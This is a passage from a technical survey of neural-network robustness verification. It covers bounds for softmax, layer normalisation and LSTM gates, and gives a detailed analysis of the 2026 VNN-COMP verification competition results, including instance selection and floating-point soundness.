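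The linear lower bound on an exponential must stay positive, or the denominator's interval could include zero and the reciprocal would have no upper bound. A line tangent to eˣ at t reaches zero at t − 1, so t must be less than 1 above the interval's lower end. This makes the bound very loose on a wide interval. Between −2 and 2, for example, t must be below −1, and even the tangent at −1 reaches only 1.47 at 2, where the exponential is 7.39.

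Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, use curved bounds instead. The first pair again uses the sum of exponentials and its reciprocal, but keeps the curve wherever it bends in the direction the bound requires. The second pair uses the logarithm of the softmax output, which is a concave function of the scores. They prove that the second pair's upper bound is always at least as tight as the first pair's.

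The case of two scores shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the difference between the scores lies between −2 and 2. When the scores are equal, each output is exactly 0.5, and the upper bounds there are:

| Upper bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.527 |
| Wei and colleagues, logarithm | 0.665 |
| Wei and colleagues, reciprocal | 0.790 |
| Constant (the largest possible output) | 0.881 |
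| Earlier linear bound | 0.912 |

At this point the linear bound is looser than one that ignores the scores altogether, because each step in computing it adds error. Even the best curved bound is far from the convex hull, although softmax over two scores is just a sigmoid.

For use in a backward pass, Wei and colleagues replace each curved bound with a tangent plane at the centre of the box, so they linearise once at the end rather than at every step. On a medium-sized MNIST network with attention, at ε = 5/256, the best new bounds certified 71.6% of images, compared with 30.0% for the old linear bounds. On a classifier of film reviews, the gains were at most 2.2 percentage points. No single bound was best on every image. Across nine MNIST settings, the best one certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and all four together certified 2,628.

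Vertex-Softmax was tighter on average than the logarithmic bounds at every sequence length in tests on random networks. With 128 scores, it was also 24 times faster.

According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) gives an exact method for finding the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, but only for networks whose attention uses sparsemax, a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax. Liu and colleagues note that this method doesn't scale as well as relaxation.

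### Depth and sequence length

Shi and colleagues presented what they believed was the first verifier for transformers. They tested it on classifiers of Yelp reviews by moving the vector of one word, and compared the certified distance with the distance to the nearest real word that changed the answer. On average, the certified distance was 48% of that distance with one layer and 7% with three. Part of the gap may not be due to loose bounds, because a vector that matches no real word could change the answer at a shorter distance. Interval bound propagation performed very poorly, certifying a distance of about 0.0003 with one layer and less than a billionth with three.

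Long sequences also make verification harder because every output of an attention layer depends on every token, so a backward pass through the layer has to keep coefficients for all pairs of positions. Shi and colleagues instead carry linear bounds forwards through the attention layers, in terms of the perturbed words only, and use the backward pass elsewhere. On small networks this took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 seconds for a fully backward pass, and certified nearly the same distances.

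### Why layer normalisation is harder than batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is affine in a finished network because its mean and standard deviation are fixed. Layer normalisation computes both afresh from the coordinates of the current vector:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/√(v + η),

where m and v are the mean and variance of x₁, …, xₙ, and η is a small constant. A learned scale and shift usually follow, but they are affine and cause no difficulty. Every output depends on every coordinate, and the denominator moves with the input.

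For a vector with two coordinates, ignoring η, x₁ − m is (x₁ − x₂)/2 and the standard deviation is |x₁ − x₂|/2, so z₁ is always 1 or −1. If x₁ lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, z₁ is always 1. But the numerator and the standard deviation each lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a range of 1/3 to 3 for z₁. Batch normalisation with a fixed mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1 would give a range of 0.5 to 1.5, which interval bounds find exactly.

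The bounds get looser when an interval for xᵢ − m contains zero, because Shi and colleagues then have to use zero as the linear lower bound on (xᵢ − m)². If this happens for many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation approaches zero, so the upper bound on the outputs becomes very large.

The outputs zᵢ are bounded for any input, because they sum to zero and their squares sum to at most n. No coordinate can therefore exceed √(n − 1) in size, as *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out. The same facts give a safe bound for the subproblem with μ = 0, where the size of λᵀz is at most √n times the Euclidean norm of λ after the mean of its entries is subtracted from each entry. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the outputs as lying on an ellipsoid and proves a similar result for RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract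 the mean.

Such a limit keeps errors bounded, but it is the same for every box. With 256 coordinates, it allows magnitudes up to 16, while a typical normalised value has a magnitude of about 1.

Shi and colleagues therefore subtract the mean and leave out the division, which makes the layer affine. The next table compares this with standard layer normalisation and with no normalisation. The last column gives the certified distance as an average share of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. SST is a collection of film reviews.

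| Network | Normalisation | Accuracy | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7% | 0.13% |
| Yelp, 1 layer | None | 91.4% | 49% |
| Yelp, 1 layer | Mean only | 91.5% | 48% |
| SST, 2 layers | Standard | 82.5% | 0.017% |
| SST, 2 layers | None | 83.5% | 50% |
| SST, 2 layers | Mean only | 83.5% | 50% |

Leaving out the division hardly changed the accuracy and made the bounds hundreds or thousands of times tighter by this measure. But the networks had at most three layers, and the experiment doesn't show that a large language model would train as well without the division.

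Later work has mostly kept the workaround. Liu and colleagues' 2026 networks also normalise without computing the variance, and the vision transformers in the annual verification competition replace layer normalisation too. These networks are therefore easier to certify than standard ones of the same size. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN list transformers among the architectures it supports, but support for an operation doesn't guarantee useful bounds on it.

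*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes BandNorm, a replacement for layer normalisation built from affine pieces so that a solver can check it exactly. The verifier may still return "unknown" if a perturbation crosses from one piece to another. Removing the final normalisation avoids this. If the perturbation then affects only the input to the last affine layer, the model is robust exactly when the correct answer's margin over every wrong answer exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two answers' weights.

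### Gates in recurrent networks

An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory vector. At each step it multiplies the old memory by a gate, which is a vector of sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1. It then adds a second gate times a tanh of the new input. A third gate scales the output.

Gate products are easier than attention products. Each gate entry multiplies only one other number, so no two products in the same layer share a factor. The layer subproblem therefore splits into separate products with four corners each. The sigmoids and tanhs are also simple.

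A verifier can also bound σ(x)·tanh(y) as a single function, which gives tighter bounds than bounding the factors first. For a fixed y, the subproblem in x is the sigmoid problem, which has a closed-form solution, so the verifier only has to search over y. In 2019, Ko and colleagues used gradient descent to find bounding planes for such functions, but Shi and colleagues considered this too slow for transformers, which contain far more products.

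LSTMs are difficult to verify mainly because the network gets deeper with each step of the sequence. Each step applies the same layers to the previous step's memory, so a sequence of 50 words produces a network 50 times as deep as a single step, and the looseness in each step's bounds carries over to the next.

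## Which layers verifiers handled in the 2026 competition

If practice matches the theory, verifiers should handle affine layers and component-wise activations well, max-pooling less well, and attention worst. The networks in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, contain nearly all the layers covered so far, so the results allow a rough check.

### How the competition worked

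Eleven teams entered 13 tools. Each problem, called an instance, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks and properties came in standard file formats (ONNX and VNN-LIB), and the tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. There was no bonus for speed.

A benchmark, which is a set of related instances, entered the regular track if at least half the participants voted for it. This left 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 correct answers and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

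The results favour α,β-CROWN somewhat, because its developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

### What the developers say their tools support

| Tool | Supported networks and layers |
|---|---|
| Bright | Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU |
| nnenum | ReLU networks with any standard linear layer; some residual connections, added in 2026 |
| NNV | Feedforward, convolutional, recurrent and graph networks |
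| Agate | Most common operations, except those whose output size depends on the input |
| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others |
| α,β-CROWN | Convolution, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks, transformers; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and others |

These descriptions can omit operations that a tool handles. Bright's description doesn't mention residual connections or batch normalisation, but Bright solved 122 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100 networks that contain both, and 140 of 200 on a similar TinyImageNet network. This fits the theory, because both operations are affine in a trained network.

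A tool can also accept a network without being able to prove that a property holds. SobolBox accepts any network because it only runs the network on sampled inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developers call its "holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound", so the counts of proofs below exclude them.

### Results by layer type

Proofs are a better test than refutations of whether a verifier can handle a layer. A verifier needs bounds on every layer to prove a property, but it can refute one just by running the network and searching for an input that violates the property.

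The next table gives the results of the best tool on nine benchmarks. The last column gives the best total for the same benchmark a year earlier, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Layers besides affine ones | Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Tools with a proof | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
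| ReLU | ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 12 | 186 |
| ReLU | Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 62 | 45 | 17 | 8 | 62 |
| ReLU, with residual connections and batch normalisation | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 7 | 129 |
| ReLU, with residual connections and batch normalisation | TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 39 | 6 | 175 |
| ReLU, sigmoid | Distribution shift | 72 | 64 | 8 | 9 | 72 |
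| ReLU, max-pooling | VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Sign, max-pooling | Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 43 |
| Softmax attention | ViT (vision transformers) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 5 | 125 |
| ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | Power grids (ml4acopf) | 69 | 62 | 6 | 7 | 63 |

Two entries leave out a higher score. In 2025, NNV received credit for 190 CIFAR-100 proofs, some of which conflicted with other tools' counterexamples. In 2026, ACT reported all 200 ViT properties as proved and received full points.

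There are good reasons to doubt ACT's ViT results. ACT typically took about a second per instance, even on many instances where α,β-CROWN ran out of time. On CORA, a benchmark of plain ReLU networks, it solved 6 of 180 instances, while the best tools solved 152. On the distribution-shift benchmark, it gave a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample for seven of the eight false properties. Such errors would be hard to detect on the ViT benchmark, because its proposers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT's answers may still be correct, but 123 is a safer estimate of what verifiers can prove.

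The sigmoid results agree with the theory, since six tools solved every instance. The power-grid results do too, because sine, cosine and squaring are component-wise. However, the trained power-grid network contains only affine layers and ReLUs. The proposers appended the other functions to check physical constraints that the older specification format couldn't express.

Fewer tools succeeded on max-pooling than its easy subproblem would suggest. VGG16, which uses max-pooling, is by far the largest network in the competition, so some tools may have failed because of its size. CCTSDB-YOLO, a smaller benchmark with max-pooling, was in the extended track, which fewer tools entered, and four tools solved all 39 of its instances.

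No tool proved any traffic-sign property in 2025 or 2026. This is expected given the loose relaxation of sign layers, but the evidence is weak because most of the properties were false. At most two could have been proved in 2025 and at most nine in 2026.

The benchmark uses five perturbation sizes for each image, and the run times repeat in a pattern of five, with α,β-CROWN usually finding counterexamples faster as the perturbation grows. Eight of the nine unsolved instances come first in their group of five, so they presumably have the smallest perturbation. Their properties are the most likely to hold, and any counterexamples would be the hardest to find.

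### What changed since 2025

More tools can now prove properties of networks with unusual layers. Excluding SobolBox and ACT, the number of such tools rose from three to seven on power grids, from three to five on ViT and from three to four on VGG16. The competition grew from seven tools to 13, so part of the increase comes from new entrants.

All three benchmarks, and traffic signs, moved from the extended track to the regular one. (Ladner and colleagues' overview of layer types still lists them as extended, but their results count them as regular.)

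The best tool's totals are harder to compare because at least some of the instances changed, although the benchmarks kept their names and sizes. On Collins RUL, for example, 39 properties were true and 23 false in 2025, compared with 45 true and 17 false in 2026.

NeuralSAT's results give a rough idea of how much the instances differed between the two competitions, because both reports list the same version of its code. On CIFAR-100, it went from 112 correct answers to 137. If the listing is accurate, the 2026 instances were probably easier, which may also explain much of α,β-CROWN's rise from 129 to 160. On TinyImageNet, NeuralSAT fell from 153 to 136 while α,β-CROWN rose from 175 to 177, so α,β-CROWN may have improved more than its small gain suggests.

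On ViT, the best total was nearly the same in both years, 125 and 123. PyRAT's total fell from 83 to 70 and NeuralSAT's from 67 to 63. These results show no sign that attention became easier to verify within a year.

### Size, inputs and training

The benchmarks differ in much more than their layers. The next table lists some of them by number of parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
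|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62% |
| Distribution shift | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

A network's size alone explains little about whether verifiers could handle it. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties. But some of those properties let only one pixel change, while others let every pixel change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in less than 30 seconds each and took between 17 and 19 minutes on each of the other three.

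Most tools can also fail on a small network. The drone-control network has 275 parameters and ReLU as its only nonlinearity, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties of it. NNV and PyRAT found a few counterexamples, and the other tools solved no instances. The properties concern the stability of a controlled system, and the time limit was under half a minute per instance.

The number of inputs that can vary matters more. The cGAN networks all have only five inputs, and some contain vision transformers. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input box into pieces small enough that even a loose relaxation becomes fairly tight, which isn't practical for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

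The evidence on sigmoids is weaker for the same reason. The distribution-shift networks take an MNIST image and a short code that describes how to distort it. The image's 784 pixels are fixed, so only the code varies, and it makes up just eight of the 792 inputs. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about sigmoid networks in which every pixel can change.

The totals also depend on how the proposers selected instances. For ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. The 62% for ViT is therefore a success rate on hard cases, and the rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

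This effect can be strong, as a new benchmark of convolutional networks shows. Its proposer trained six networks with MTL-IBP, a certified training method described earlier, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, 5% of the runs timed out. He then chose 60 instances, including 18 that had timed out and another 18 that had taken more than 100 seconds. In the competition, the best tool solved 38 of the 60, or 63%. This is almost the same rate as for the vision transformers, although the convolutional networks have no attention layers and were trained to be verifiable.

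Two other benchmarks change one factor at a time. ReluSplitter rewrites a ReLU network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. The layers and the property stay the same, but the proof gets harder. The CORA benchmark keeps the architecture fixed and varies the dataset and the training method. The best tools proved 25 of its properties, refuted 127 and left 28 open, with about 30 seconds per instance. The summary results don't separate the original networks from the rewritten ones, or one training method from another, so they can't be used to measure either effect.

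SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives a rough measure of how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. On a malware-detection benchmark it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the best tool. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, and on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it proved none.

### Real arithmetic and floating point

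Most verifiers model a network that computes exactly, but a deployed network rounds at every step, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, because 100,000,001 gets rounded to 100,000,000, and 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors and software libraries add up long sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

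The affine layers cause much of this error, although they are the easiest to bound in theory. Each 32-bit operation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A 3-by-3 convolution over 512 channels, as in the last layers of VGG16, sums 4,608 products. In the worst case, the error is roughly 0.0003 times the sum of the products' absolute values. The total error is typically far smaller because most of the individual rounding errors cancel.

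Sign layers can amplify rounding errors, because the output jumps from 1 to −1 if rounding moves an input from just above zero to just below it.

A wide margin keeps a proof valid despite rounding errors. If the largest violation is at most −0.2 and rounding can change it by at most 0.001, the deployed network's violation is at most −0.199. To make this argument rigorous, a verifier must bound the network's rounding errors and also round its own calculations in the safe direction. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They don't make this claim for GPUs, and PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in the 2026 competition.

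In 2025, the competition's organisers found that some counterexamples close to the boundary violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with a strict check and one that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

NNV's score changed the most on CIFAR-100. Its 190 "holds" answers put it in first place under the strict check, but 19 of them counted as wrong with the tolerance, which put it last. Rounding may not be the cause, however. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, so not all of its "holds" answers are proofs.

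In 2026, the organisers required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed set. They ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment, which led to three possible outcomes:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had reported a proof lost points.
- If the output came within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the counterexample earned full points, but tools that had reported a proof kept theirs.
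- Otherwise, the counterexample was wrong.

Under this rule, one property can count as both proved and refuted, which seems to have happened on a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN reported 34 properties as true and 16 as false, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 as false. None of the three lost points, so verifiers received credit for both answers on at least one property.

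Most of the wrong answers in 2026 probably had more ordinary causes. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, 86 of them on safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Nnenum gave 58, 54 of them on safeNLP. These networks are among the simplest in the competition, so the two tools' errors on them are better evidence of faults in the software than of difficulty with the layers.

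Only a few benchmarks have answers known in advance. One is SAT ReLU, which encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks. SuperSimple got 14 of its 100 instances wrong, although the bounding methods it uses are mathematically sound. The encoding accepts an input only if one output is at most zero, and valid inputs give exactly zero, so there is no margin for rounding error. This may explain some of the wrong answers. On the competition's version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 instances correctly and one incorrectly, even though α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed the benchmark.

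The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output a proof with every "holds" answer, so that a separate program could check the proof. This would catch many software errors, but it would close the floating-point gap only if the proofs also covered the rounding in the deployed network.
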